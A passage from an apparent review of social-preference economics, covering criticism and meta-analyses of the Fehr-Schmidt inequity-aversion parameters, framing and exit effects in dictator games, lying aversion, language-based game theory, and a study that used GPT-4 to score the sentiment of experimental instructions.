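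The game theorist Avner Shaked attacked this procedure in a pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (Shaked, 2005), and again in *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (Shaked, 2006). The ultimatum data allow any β from 0.5 up to 1 for the 40 percent who offered half, and Shaked argued that Fehr and Schmidt picked 0.6 because it suited the other games they wanted to explain. Their explanation of competition among five responders requires a β below 0.83, and their explanation of contributions under the threat of punishment requires some players with a β of at least 0.6.

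The choice of parameter values makes a large difference to the predictions. With the 1999 distribution, the chance that at least one of five responders is selfish is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, close to the figure of about 80 percent that Fehr and Schmidt took from the experiment. Shaked calculated that if the highest β were 0.84 instead of 0.6, the predicted rate of competitive outcomes would fall to 50 percent, because 40 percent of proposers would no longer want to keep nearly everything.

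Shaked also objected to the way the table pairs α with β. The ultimatum data did not record how the same person behaved as proposer and as responder, so they could not show whether envious people also feel guilty about being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed they do, and their account of punishment depends on that assumption. In the earlier four-player example with punishment, full contributions can be an equilibrium if the group has one member with α = 4 and β = 0.6, or two with α = 1 and β = 0.6. About 61 percent of groups drawn from the 1999 population would meet this condition, but only about 22 percent would if α and β were unrelated. Even 61 percent is generous because, as Shaked noted, the proof assumes that everyone else in the group is completely selfish.

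Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the inequity aversion literature as a case study in how the field should raise its standards. They complained, among other things, that Fehr and Schmidt had changed the distribution in three later papers on employment and other contracts. In those papers, 60 percent of people are selfish and the other 40 percent have α = 2 and β = 0.6.

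Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied in *On Inequity Aversion* that they had never claimed to have estimated the distribution. In the original article, they said they had "chosen" it because it was consistent with the ultimatum data, and they called the comparison with other games a "rather crude" first test. They later reduced the four types to two because the contract games were too complicated to solve with four, and they used the same two in all three papers. They also argued that several of their main results, including the one about competing proposers, hold for any distribution.

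The reply also compared predictions with behaviour in one of the contract experiments. The average wage was 15.0, as predicted, and workers' average effort was 5.2, compared with a predicted 5.4. But employers paid an average bonus of 10.4, more than the predicted 6.2. Fehr and Schmidt said the contract experiments were not designed to test their theory and that they had used it only to interpret the results.

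Binmore and Shaked wrote in a rejoinder that none of their factual claims had been challenged, either in this reply or in *Blaming the Messenger* (Eckel and Gintis, 2009), a separate defence of Fehr and Schmidt.

The critics were right that the numbers in the 1999 table are not measurements, and that the theory gets only weak support from matching games that may have influenced the choice of numbers. Fehr and Schmidt also became less cautious for a time, writing in a later survey, quoted in Shaked's pamphlet, that the model "yields quantitatively accurate predictions" across many games. But the objection does not affect the results that hold for every distribution, and it leaves open whether the chosen numbers were roughly correct. Testing that requires new data on people whose α and β are both known.

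### The same people in four games

Blanco and colleagues estimated both parameters for each of 61 students. The α values fit the 1999 distribution well, with no significant difference (p = 0.62), but the β values differed significantly (p = 0.01). Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that the two parameters were linked, but the correlation was −0.03. They had also ruled out a β higher than α, which 23 of the students had.

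The students also made offers in the ultimatum game, contributed to a two-person public good and played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. Each student played every game and both roles, and nobody learned any results until the end. Blanco and colleagues could therefore test whether the model predicted how many students would make a certain choice, and also which students would make it.

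The model seems to predict how many people offer half in the ultimatum game better than it predicts which people do. It implies that everyone with a β above 0.5 should offer half. In the 2006 version, 33 students had a β above 0.5, and 29 students offered half. However, only 18 of the 33 (55 percent) offered half, compared with 42 percent of the students with a β below 0.5, and the difference is not statistically significant.

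The same thing happened with the public good. Each pound contributed paid both players £0.70, so the model predicts that nobody with a β below 0.3 would contribute. Twenty students had a β that low and 17 students contributed nothing, so the totals are again close. However, 13 of those 20 did contribute. Most of the students who contributed nothing had a β above 0.3, which the model allows if they expected little from their partner.

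The second player in the sequential prisoner's dilemma knows what the first has done, so wrong expectations cannot explain the choice. Mutual cooperation paid each player £14, and defecting against a cooperator paid the defector £17 and the cooperator £7. Returning cooperation is better if 14 is more than 17 − 10β, which again requires a β above 0.3. Two-thirds of the students had a β that high, but only 38 percent cooperated after the first player did. Either the dictator choices overstated the students' concern for others, or something in the prisoner's dilemma weakened that concern.

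Blanco and colleagues concluded that the model often predicts a group's behaviour but is less accurate for its members, although in one case it predicted individuals and failed for the group. They suggest that the model captures different motives in different games, and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. For example, someone who rejects low offers because they resent greed may not particularly mind having less than others.

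With 61 students and one decision in most roles, chance and inattention could also hide a real but moderate relationship. In a larger study of the Danish population, published by Hedegaard and colleagues in 2021, people who gave up money in simple choices to help someone poorer than themselves also contributed more to a public good and were more trustworthy in a trust game, even though the experiments were spread over more than a year. Both results can be true if concern for people who have less is fairly stable and the dislike of having less than others depends more on the situation.

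### What hundreds of estimates have in common

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected every estimate of the Fehr-Schmidt parameters they could find. They searched 1,916 articles that cited the model and kept 40, which contained 145 estimates of α and 144 of β. All the experiments involved real money, and most used college students.

Nunnari and Pozzi combined the estimates using a statistical model in which each estimate is the sum of an overall mean, a deviation for the study, a further deviation for the particular estimate and sampling error. Unlike a simple average, this model gives more weight to precise estimates and does not count several estimates from one study as independent evidence. This limits the influence of articles that reported many estimates from the same people; one article contributed 21 values of α. The articles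 gave too little information to calculate the precision of 78 estimates, so Nunnari and Pozzi approximated it from the others.

The December 2022 version of their analysis gives a mean α of 0.467 (95 percent credible interval 0.302 to 0.642) and a mean β of 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). An earlier version from the same year, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), used only 85 estimates from 26 articles and gives a mean α of 0.426. The 1999 distribution implies an average β of 0.315, close to the December 2022 estimate, but an average α of 0.85, nearly twice the December 2022 estimate.

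With the newer averages, a person who is ahead would pay up to about 49 cents to give the other person a dollar, and a person who is behind would pay up to about 32 cents to take a dollar away from the other person.

Many of the estimates conflict with the assumptions of the original model. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 are zero or negative, and 36 are negative by more than chance can easily explain. The median α is only 0.12. Of the 144 estimates of β, 21 are zero or negative. In the 140 cases with estimates of both parameters, α is larger than β in only 57, and the correlation between them is 0.04. The overall mean of α is higher than that of β, but the difference is not statistically significant.

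A negative α can describe someone who is happy for others to get more than they do, so it is not necessarily a mistake. A linear altruist who values another person's money *a* times as much as their own makes the same choices as someone with α = −*a*/(1 + *a*) and β = *a*/(1 + *a*). If *a* is 0.25, α is −0.2 and β is 0.2. With a negative α, however, the formula is no longer a model of inequality aversion.

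### Games and individual choices give different answers

Hardly any of the variation between estimates comes from sampling error, so running the same experiments with more people would not make the results agree. About 42 percent of the variation in α is between estimates from the same study, and 58 percent is between studies.

The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Nunnari and Pozzi compared games in which a person's earnings depend on what others do, such as the ultimatum game, with choices that one person makes alone, such as dictator games. The statistical model gives these means:

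| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **Games with other active players** | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| **Individual choices** | 0.24 | 0.37 |

A responder with an α of 0.83 would reject offers below 3.1 out of 10, and one with an α of 0.24 would reject offers below 1.6. For individual choices, the median estimate of α is −0.07, so the positive mean comes from a minority of high values.

Nunnari and Pozzi take the gap in α as support for the view that estimates from games combine a dislike of inequality with reciprocity. This fits the mini-ultimatum results, but competition may also make people less generous, as Fehr and colleagues suspected when students who had just bargained became less interested in the total payoff. Competition better explains the lower β in games, because anger at a greedy proposer would not obviously reduce guilt about being ahead. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that β may also be lower in games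 because people feel more responsible for an advantage when they alone created it.

Most of the evidence for this gap comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways. Yang, Onderstal and Schram (2016) estimated the parameters in both kinds of task in a single experiment. Nunnari and Pozzi list it among several studies whose discussion of α agrees with their finding. Estimates of envy therefore depend on the task, and an α from an ultimatum game poorly predicts how someone will divide money when nobody has made them an offer.

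Other differences between the studies had less effect. Participants in southern Europe had a higher β than those in northern Europe and the United States. Online and laboratory experiments gave similar results. Students did not differ detectably from other people, but the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in α.

### Are some results missing?

If researchers or journals prefer results that confirm inequality aversion, the published averages will be too high. A common check is to see whether imprecise estimates are scattered evenly around the mean, as they should be without selective publication. Nunnari and Pozzi found no imprecise, strongly negative values of α and no imprecise, very high values of β. They also found a suspicious jump in the number of results just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, although few estimates lie near it.

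Correcting for the relationship between the estimates' precision and their size lowers the mean α to 0.34 (95 percent interval 0.19 to 0.49) and raises the mean β to 0.40 (0.33 to 0.48). Among significant results, very small p-values are much more common than values just below 0.05, as expected if the effects are real. Nunnari and Pozzi find no compelling evidence of publication bias.

They also note that the gaps may come from the experiments themselves. For example, the method of Blanco and colleagues can only produce values of α from 0 to 4.5 and values of β from 0 to 1. This explanation makes deliberate suppression of results less likely, but it doesn't make the average α more accurate, because recording altruists as having an α of zero pushes the average up. The corrected mean α also drops to 0.19 if we keep only the estimates whose precision the articles reported. The average β is much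 more reliable than the average α.

### Why the average person is misleading

A person with the average parameters would reject offers below 2.4 out of 10, which is realistic. But their β of 0.331 is too low for them to give anything in the dictator game, which requires a β of 0.5, or to cooperate with a cooperator in the running example, which requires 0.4. The gifts and cooperation that do occur come from people whose β is well above the average, so predictions require some idea of how preferences are distributed.

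Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk addressed this in 2019 with a finite-mixture model, which assumes that the population contains a few types and estimates the parameters and the share of each type at the same time. For one of their estimates, based on students in Zurich, Nunnari and Pozzi list three values of α:

| α | Share | What a person who is behind would do |
|---|---|---|
| **−0.159** | 40.5% | Give up 1 to bring the other person at least 5.3 |
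| **−0.065** | 47.4% | Give up 1 to bring the other person at least 14.4 |
| **0.437** | 12.1% | Give up 1 to make the other person lose at least 3.3 |

Two-fifths of these students would make a moderate sacrifice to help a richer person, and one in eight would pay to hurt one. The average α doesn't show this variation. It is −0.042, close to the value for someone who doesn't care about people who are better off. The variation matters because a single hostile participant can have a large effect in a game where anyone can destroy the money.

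### The Equality Equivalence Test

Estimates like these depend on the utility function the researcher chose. In 2015, the economist Rudolf Kerschbamer proposed a simpler method, the Equality Equivalence Test, which classifies people without assuming a particular utility function. It measures how much money someone needs in an unequal division to find it as good as an equal one.

Suppose the equal division is 10 each. In one list of choices, the alternative gives the other person 15, and the amount for the chooser rises step by step from below 10 to above 10. In another list, the alternative gives the other person only 5. A selfish chooser ignores the other person and switches to the unequal division at 10 in both lists. Other people switch earlier or later:

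| | Switches when the other gets 15 | Switches when the other gets 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | at 10 | at 10 |
| **Altruistic** | below 10 | above 10 |
| **Inequality-averse** | above 10 | above 10 |
| **Spiteful** | above 10 | below 10 |
| **Inequality-loving** | below 10 | below 10 |

An altruist, for example, accepts 9 instead of 10 so that the other person can have 15, but wants more than 10 before agreeing to an option that leaves the other person with 5. Four more types care about the other person in only one of the lists. Someone who switches at 10 in the first list and above 10 in the second cares about people who have less and is indifferent to people who have more.

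The switching points also give Fehr-Schmidt parameters. Someone who finds 11 for themselves and 15 for the other person as good as 10 each has an α of (11 − 10)/(15 − 11), or 0.25. If they find 9 and 15 as good as 10 each, their α is −1/6. Unlike the ultimatum game, the test can detect a negative α. Because the other person is passive, reciprocity and beliefs about what they will do don't affect the choices. However, someone who cares only a little about others may look selfish if the steps in the list are too large.

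### Types in student and general populations

*Other-Regarding Preferences and Redistributive Politics*, by Epper, Fehr and Senn, used a clustering procedure to group a broad sample of Swiss voters by how they divided money, without deciding in advance what the groups should look like. The procedure found three groups. The largest was inequality-averse, a somewhat smaller one was altruistic and cared about the total amount of money and about those who had least, and a minority was mainly selfish.

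Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) found the same three types in several data sets in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*. Their model with only three types predicted new choices about as well as one with separate parameters for each person. Fehr and Charness also conclude from the wider literature that purely selfish people are a minority.

Inequality aversion appears to be much more common in the general Swiss population than among the Zurich students, of whom only about 12 percent disliked being behind. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks and methods of forming groups, but it fits the weaker taste for equality that Fehr and colleagues found among economics students. A model fitted to students may underestimate how many people would give up money for equality.

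The share of people classed as selfish depends heavily on the definition. A "mainly selfish" group in a clustering study can include people who help when it costs them little, like the selfish type in Andreoni and Miller's data. So even if few people are purely selfish, many may still act selfishly when helping is expensive.

### Do generous people also punish?

All these types are estimated from choices about how to divide money. If they also predicted other social behaviour, researchers could measure a person's type once and use it everywhere. In *Econographics*, Chapman and colleagues measured 21 economic behaviours in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and tested how they correlate.

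The measures of prosociality fell into separate, nearly unrelated clusters rather than on a single scale from selfish to social. Generosity, trust and returning trust went together, but willingness to punish belonged to a different cluster, and so did dislike of inequality. Someone who gives a lot to a stranger is therefore not much more likely than anyone else to pay to punish a free rider.

This result is compatible with the three types found in Switzerland. Epper and colleagues grouped people by one kind of choice, while Chapman and colleagues grouped many kinds of choices by how strongly they were correlated. An altruistic group can exist even if only some of its members punish. But the result is a problem for models that use the same parameters to explain altruism and punishment. In the Fehr-Schmidt account of the public-goods game with punishment, the people who enforce cooperation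 must have both a high α and a high β, but neither Blanco and colleagues nor Nunnari and Pozzi found that the two tend to occur together.

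## Choices that change when the payoffs do not

Estimates of α and β vary widely, but whatever their values, outcome-based utility functions predict that each person ranks the possible divisions of money in a fixed order, because they assume that people care only about who gets how much. A dictator who would rather split 10 equally than keep it all should still prefer the equal split if the experimenter adds a third option that the dictator doesn't want, or renames an option without changing the money.

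The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment mostly chose consistently, but only the amounts changed from one task to the next. Other researchers have kept the payoffs the same and changed the list of options, what the recipient knows, or the words in the instructions.

### An option to take a dollar

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave both members of each pair $5 and the dictator another $5. Dictators in the first group could give up to $5 to the other person. Those in the second could also take $1 from the other person, and those in the third could take up to $5. A fourth group had the same options as the third, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. Each student took part in only one version.

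| Options | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give only** | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| **Give, or take $1** | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| **Give, or take up to $5** | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| **Same, with earned money** | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

In the outcome-based formulas covered so far, a dictator's utility rises up to the best transfer and falls after it. Someone who prefers giving $2.50 to giving nothing must therefore also prefer it to taking $1. Only people who would otherwise have given nothing should choose the new option to take money. The share of givers should therefore stay the same, but it halved when that option was added.

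An outcome-based utility function with a more unusual shape could explain part of this, if some people would rather give $2.50 than nothing but would most like to take $1. It could not explain why an old option becomes more popular when a new one is added. According to Capraro and colleagues, only 20 percent of dictators took the dollar, so about 45 percent neither gave nor took, compared with 29 percent who gave nothing in the first group. The fall in giving is statistically significant, but with so few participants, the increase in people who neither gave nor took could be due to chance.

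Giving also fell in later experiments. In a replication by Cappelen, Nielsen and others, cited in Abraham and Krčál's *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (2026), the share of givers fell from 74 to 34 percent. In Abraham and Krčál's own experiment with 71 Czech dictators, it fell from 64 to 42 percent (p = 0.057).

List suggests that people infer from the options what is expected of them. In the standard game, giving nothing is the most selfish choice, and the experimenter seems to be inviting a gift. When taking is possible, a dictator can give nothing and still appear fairly decent. Bardsley, who had found a similar effect in an earlier experiment, is more sceptical and thinks gifts in the dictator game may be an artefact of participants doing what the experiment seems to demand. Both explanations also fit the fourth group, where 66 percent of dictators left the earned money as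 it was.

Abraham and Krčál asked dictators, after they had made their choice, what they thought the recipient expected. The average answer changed from receiving about €1 to losing about €0.70 when taking was possible. This supports List's explanation, although the dictators may have been justifying their choices. In another version, recipients decided whether to enter the game, and the share of givers fell only from 50 to 43 percent when taking was possible. Abraham and Krčál see this as a sign that giving depends less on the available options in a more natural setting. But the difference between the falls in the two versions is not statistically significant, so the evidence for this is weak.

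### Paying to leave quietly

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked 40 students to divide $10 with a stranger who didn't know about the game. After the students had chosen a division, the experimenters offered them $9 to leave. If a student accepted, the stranger would get nothing and never learn about the game. Eleven of the 40 accepted, including two who had planned to keep the full $10.

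Outcome-based utility cannot explain why a dictator would leave with $9. A selfish or spiteful dictator does better by staying and keeping $10, and an altruistic one does better by staying and giving away $1. A Fehr-Schmidt dictator values leaving at 9 − 9β and staying to keep everything at 10 − 10β, which is higher for any β below 1.

Guilt aversion can explain why some dictators leave. Suppose a dictator whose guilt has strength g thinks the recipient expects $3. Keeping all $10 is worth 10 − 3g, and giving $3 is worth 7. Leaving is worth 9, with no guilt, because a recipient who never hears of the game expects nothing. The dictator will leave if g is above one-third. Without the option to leave, a dictator with g between one-third and 1 would keep everything, and one with a higher g would give $3. Both leave when they can, which fits the finding that the size of the planned gift hardly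 predicted who left.

In a second study, Dana and colleagues compared the usual game with a private one, in which the recipient got any gift as part of the payment for another task and never knew where it came from. Only one dictator paid to leave the private game. Dictators seem to have left the usual game more because of what the recipient would know or expect than because they found the decision unpleasant or wanted to avoid feeling selfish, since those two reasons should have led them to leave the private game too.

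Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012), in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences*, found that people share significantly less when they can avoid situations in which sharing is possible. In some cases, participants who opted out of the game got as much as a dictator who kept everything. Some participants were "reluctant sharers", who share if they have to play but prefer to avoid the game. For example, a reluctant sharer who has to play might keep 7 out of 10 and give away 3, even though they could keep all 10. If they can avoid the game, they opt out and take 10, leaving the other person with 0. Lazear and colleagues modeled such people with a utility function that depends on both the payoffs and whether there is an opportunity to share.

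People also avoid requests outside the laboratory. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier studied a door-to-door fundraising campaign in which some households received a flier about the visit the day before. These households were less likely to open the door. When the flier included a box to tick if they didn't want a visit, donations fell too, although the drop was statistically significant only for small donations.

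These results do not show that all generosity comes from a wish to look good. Most dictators in the first study by Dana and colleagues turned down the $9 and gave an average of $2.28. Some of them may have cared about the recipient, while others may have disliked looking selfish but not enough to give up a dollar.

### Looking fair to others

Fehr and Charness distinguish concern for self-image, which is how people see themselves, from concern for social image, which is how others see them. They treat both as motives alongside concern for other people's payoffs.

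Andreoni and Bernheim proposed a model of social image for the dictator game. If the total is 1 and the dictator keeps x, the dictator's utility is

U = f(x, m) + t × g(x − ½),

where m is the dictator's image and t is how much they care about fairness. The function f rises with both money and image, and g is highest when the split is equal. The audience, which includes the recipient and perhaps the experimenter, cannot see t and has to infer it from the gift.

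One reason so many gifts are exactly half is that giving slightly less saves little money but can make the dictator look much less fair. Ockenfels and Bolton's model does not easily explain this pattern.

Andreoni and Bernheim tested the model by sometimes overriding the dictator's choice and giving the recipient a fixed amount close to zero. A recipient who got this amount couldn't tell whether the dictator had chosen it. Many more dictators then chose that amount.

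Outcome-based utility doesn't predict that dictators will give less when the experimenter might override their choice. The choice matters only when it isn't overridden, and the available divisions are then the same as usual. A dictator who judged fairness by expected payoffs would even have a reason to give more, to make up for the chance that an override leaves the recipient with almost nothing.

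### Telling the truth when a lie pays

In Gneezy's sender-receiver game, the sender knows what options A and B would pay each player. The sender tells the receiver either "Option A will earn you more money than Option B" or the reverse. The receiver, who knows nothing about the payoffs, then picks an option. If A pays the sender 5 and the receiver 6, while B pays the sender 6 and the receiver 5, a sender who wants B has to lie.

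Many senders told the truth even when a lie would have earned them more. They might have cared about the receiver's money, so Gneezy also had people choose between the same two pairs of payoffs in a dictator game. If people cared only about payoffs, and senders expected the receiver to follow their advice, choices would be the same in both games. People chose differently when no lie was involved, which suggests that many find lying itself unpleasant.

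Capraro and colleagues report similar results from versions in which the receiver makes no choice. Senders' doubts about whether the receiver will follow their advice could therefore explain at most part of their choice of message.

Some people also refuse to tell a lie that would make both players richer. An outcome-based model could explain this only if they disliked the other person's gain enough to give up money to prevent it. We would not expect such spiteful people to be generous or cooperative, but Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden found that people who told the truth in this situation gave more in the dictator game. Biziou-van Pol and others found the same and also linked truth-telling to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

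In the die-under-cup task, participants roll a die in private and report the number, which determines their pay. Nobody can tell whether a particular person has lied, but experimenters can compare all the reports with what a fair die would produce. Suppose 30 percent of participants report the best-paid number. A fair die gives this number to about 17 percent, so the other 13 percent probably lied, or about one in six of the people who rolled something else.

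Several studies of this kind have found that many people report honestly even when it costs them money. Since pay depends only on the report, someone who cared only about the payoffs would report the same number whatever they rolled, even if they wanted to save the experimenter money. Honest reports can be explained by a dislike of lying or by a concern for image, since a person who reports the highest-paying number may look like a liar even if nobody can prove it.

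### Giving the same options new names

In the trade-off game, one person chooses between two ways to divide money among three people, including themselves. One division is equal, and the other is unequal but has a larger total. Capraro and Rand, and later Tappin and Capraro, changed only the names of these options. People chose the equal division more often when it was called "more fair" and the other "less fair", and chose the larger total more often when it was called "more generous" and the equal division "less generous". In another version, participants typically chose whichever option the instructions described as the nice thing to do.

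The trade-off game has the same conflict that Engelmann and Strobel studied with economics students. If a label can change how people resolve it, the measured taste for equality depends partly on the wording. Since nobody else makes a decision in this game, beliefs about other players' choices cannot explain the effect. But participants may have taken the labels as a hint about what the experimenter wanted, as Bardsley suspects they do in dictator games.

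The name given to an action also affects responders in the ultimatum game. Eriksson and others found that responders turned down low offers more often when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff", although the money was the same. An α estimated from rejections therefore depends on the wording as well as on the proposer's alternatives.

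The best-known example is harder to interpret. People cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "community game" than in one called the "Wall Street game", but this is compatible with outcome-based utility if the name changes what players expect of each other. Inequity-averse players cooperate only when they are fairly sure their partner will too, and a friendlier name could make them sure enough. Ellingsen and others explained the effect of such names similarly, by assuming that the name changes beliefs about how altruistic the partner is.

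Adding a moral reminder to the instructions has increased giving in the dictator game and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and moral reminders reduced tax evasion in a field experiment in Norway. But *Human behaviour through a LENS* (Capraro, 2024) cites two studies in which moral messages had no effect on honesty, and one in which people who set their own pay for a task became more self-serving after a reminder of their personal standards.

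Several attempts to replicate the effect of the "take" frame have also failed. In this frame, the recipient starts with some or all of the money and the dictator decides how much to take. Unlike List's option to take money, it leaves the possible divisions unchanged, so taking 7 out of 10 is the same as keeping 7 and giving 3. Swope and others, and Krupka and Weber, found that dictators were more generous in this frame. Eckel and Grossman, Dreber and others, Halvorsen, and Hauge and others did not. Describing the same decision as giving or taking therefore has no reliable effect, while stronger moral language has a more consistent one.

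People can also use wording to their own advantage. When Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales let recipients choose the instructions the dictator would read, many chose the wording likely to earn them more.

### Utility functions that score descriptions

*Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) develops a general framework for preferences like these. It starts with a language, a set of statements that can be true or false, such as "Row cooperates" or "Column expects Row to defect". A situation is a complete and consistent description of the game in this language, and the utility function gives each situation a score.

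If the language describes only the players' strategies, the result is an ordinary game. Adding statements about beliefs allows for psychological games such as Rabin's. Adding statements about the names of the options lets utility depend on wording. For example, suppose a player's utility is their money, minus 6 if the description of their action includes the word "steal". This player will take 5 from a stranger if the action is described as "take" but not if it is described as "steal".

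A language can also be less precise than the facts, and people can prefer one situation to another only if their language can describe the difference. Suppose a shopper can describe prices only as "between $55 and $59.99" or "between $60 and $64.99". The shopper then has no preference between $59.98 and $59.99 but may strongly prefer $59.99 to $60.

Bjorndahl and colleagues apply the framework to the running example with players who hate to live up to low expectations. If Column is certain that Row will defect, Row is so indignant that defecting is worth only −1. Otherwise, Row cares only about money. Row's utility is then:

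| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Row defects, and Column was not certain of it** | 5 | 1 |
| **Row defects, and Column was certain of it** | −1 | −1 |

Column has the same preferences. This game has no Nash equilibrium, because in equilibrium each player must correctly predict what the other will do. If Row always defects, Column is certain of it, so Row would do better to cooperate. If Row always cooperates, Column doesn't expect defection, so Row would do better to defect.

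Randomising doesn't solve the problem here, although it does in ordinary games. Even if Row defects 99 percent of the time, Column isn't certain that Row will defect. Row then feels no indignation and strictly prefers to defect, so Row has no reason to randomise.

The difficulty comes from the sudden change in utility when Column becomes certain. Suppose instead that defecting lowers Row's utility by 6p, where p is the probability that Column assigned to Row's defecting, and that the same holds for Column with the roles reversed. There is an equilibrium in which each player defects with probability 2/7. Defecting earns 12/7 more money on average than cooperating, but indignation lowers the defector's utility by the same amount, so both players are willing to randomise.

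Bjorndahl and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement called rationalizability. Each player must choose a best reply to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must be consistent with the others doing the same, but they needn't be correct. Under mild conditions, every game of this type has rationalizable strategies. In the indignation game, both cooperation and defection are rationalizable, so rationalizability can't be used to predict which one people will choose.

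### Measuring the sentiment of instructions

To predict behaviour, a language-based utility function needs scores for actual words. One possible source is sentiment analysis, which uses software to estimate how positive or negative a text is. Capraro and Vanzo had used six different words for the choice in a dictator game and found that giving depended on the word. In a pilot study, 567 Americans rated these words, and Capraro compares their ratings with scores from SentiWordNet, a widely used database of words:

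| Word | People's rating | SentiWordNet |
|---|---|---|
| **Donate** | 0.355 | 0.625 |
| **Give** | 0.325 | 0 |
| **Boost** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Take** | −0.315 | 0 |
| **Demand** | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| **Steal** | −0.49 | −0.5 |

SentiWordNet scores "give" and "take" as equally neutral, but people thinking about a dictator game see them very differently, so a useful score has to account for context.

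Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, collected 61 sets of dictator game instructions from 12 articles and gave each set to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. They asked it to estimate how 1,000 people in the country of the experiment would rate keeping everything, giving half and giving everything, on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). The average scores were 2.60 for keeping everything, 5.23 for giving half and 5.37 for giving everything.

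They then calculated how much better the generous options sounded than the selfish one. If giving half scored at least as high as giving everything, they used

ΔS = score for giving half − score for keeping everything.

Otherwise, they replaced the score for giving half with the average of the two generous scores. In Capraro and Vanzo's experiment, for example, dictators could only keep everything or give everything. The generous option scored 5 points above the selfish one when the instructions used the word "steal", but only 2.5 points above when they used "boost".

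They estimated the relationship between ΔS and generosity separately within each article and then combined the results, to avoid confusing the effects of wording with differences between countries or groups of participants. A one-point increase in ΔS was associated with an increase of about 8 percentage points in the rate of prosocial behaviour (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 13). Changing the prompts in three ways gave estimates of 8 or 9 percentage points, although two of the intervals almost reached zero. The main analysis excluded one article because GPT-4 gave the same scores to all four of the article's versions.

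This is encouraging, but the analysis doesn't isolate the effect of words. Some of the experiments also varied the procedure, such as whether dictators won their role in a quiz or by rolling a die, or whether the money was real. Such changes can themselves affect giving, and GPT-4's ratings may reflect them rather than the wording. Some of the articles may also have been in GPT-4's training data, and its ratings can depend on the prompt. A cleaner test would use new instructions that differ only in wording.

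### From words to emotions and norms

Capraro's LENS model is meant to explain why a word changes behaviour, which a sentiment score doesn't do. In the model, linguistic content (L) triggers emotions (E) and suggests norms (N), which together determine the strategy (S). For instance, a dictator who reads the word "steal" may feel guilty and also think that stealing is wrong.

Some evidence supports each step. People reported different feelings and moral judgements about the same dictator game when its wording changed. In one experiment, participants who recalled being angry lied more, while those who recalled feeling guilty were more honest. In another study, encouraging people to rely on emotion increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Norms also predict behaviour in several of these games, which is the basis of the norm-based models.

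Most of this evidence comes from separate experiments, however, and it doesn't establish that wording affects choices by changing emotions and norms. Capraro acknowledges that researchers know little about how emotions and norms interact. He also describes LENS as qualitative, since it doesn't yet have a utility function. Experiments could still show that the model is wrong, for example if a label changed people's choices without changing their feelings or their views about what is right.

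Capraro develops these ideas further in a book, *The Economics of Language*. In *Behavioural economics has been missing a crucial variable* (2026), an article about the book, he argues that economists used to avoid studying wording because it was hard to measure, and that language models now make it possible to study it on a large scale. He also thinks the subject has become more urgent because people increasingly ask AI systems what to buy, how to invest and which treatment to choose, and these systems describe the options in words. The experiments make this concern plausible, but they mostly involve small sums and strangers, so they provide little evidence of how much wording matters in major decisions.

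### Can a language-based utility fit anything?

A utility function that can depend in any way on how a game is described can explain any choice after the fact. For example, we can assign the word "donate" a high score if people give more when the instructions use it, and a low score if they give less. Outcome-based utility is much easier to refute. Paying $1 to leave a dictator game contradicts every version in which people prefer more money to less when the recipient gets nothing either way.

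Language-based utility becomes testable when researchers limit it in advance. They can restrict the language. If a shopper's language has only a few price ranges, for example, the shopper should treat all prices within a range alike, which an experiment can check. They can also measure the scores independently of the choices the scores are meant to explain. The sentiment analysis by Capraro and colleagues partly does this, because GPT-4's ratings could have turned out to be unrelated to giving. But a positive relationship across existing experiments is a modest result for a theory meant to replace outcome-based utility. In their earlier review, Capraro and colleagues said they knew of no econometric study of how much behaviour language-based models explain.

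A stronger test would use existing experiments to estimate how the scores affect giving, predict giving under new instructions, and compare the errors with those of a model that ignores wording. The scores would have to reduce the errors enough to justify the extra parameters. Even if they did not, the experiments on exit and lying would still contradict outcome-based utility.

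## Adding norms and moral standards to the utility function

A language-based utility function needs a score for each way of describing an action. Instead of measuring how positive the words sound, researchers can ask people how right or wrong the action is. The simplest norm-based models add this score to the player's money:

U_i(a) = x_i(a) + w_i × N(a).

Here x_i(a) is the money player i gets from action a, and N(a) is a score for how right the action is, usually between −1 and 1. The weight w_i is the amount of money the player would give up to raise the score by 1. A player with a weight of zero cares only about money.

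Suppose a dictator has $10, and use invented ratings of −0.8 for giving nothing and 0.9 for an equal split. If w is the weight on these ratings, giving nothing is worth 10 − 0.8w and splitting equally is worth 5 + 0.9w, so the dictator prefers the equal split when w is above 5/1.7, or about 2.94. If the experimenter adds an option to take money from the recipient, giving nothing looks less bad by comparison, and its rating might rise to −0.2. The dictator then prefers the equal split only when w is above 5/1.1, or about 4.55. Someone with w = 3.5 would prefer splitting equally to giving nothing in the first game but not in the second. A shift like this could explain why fewer dictators gave in List's experiment when they could also take.

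### Whose standard the score describes

A social norm is a shared view about behaviour. An injunctive norm concerns what people ought to do, and a descriptive norm concerns what they actually do. A personal norm is an individual's own standard of right and wrong, regardless of what others approve of.

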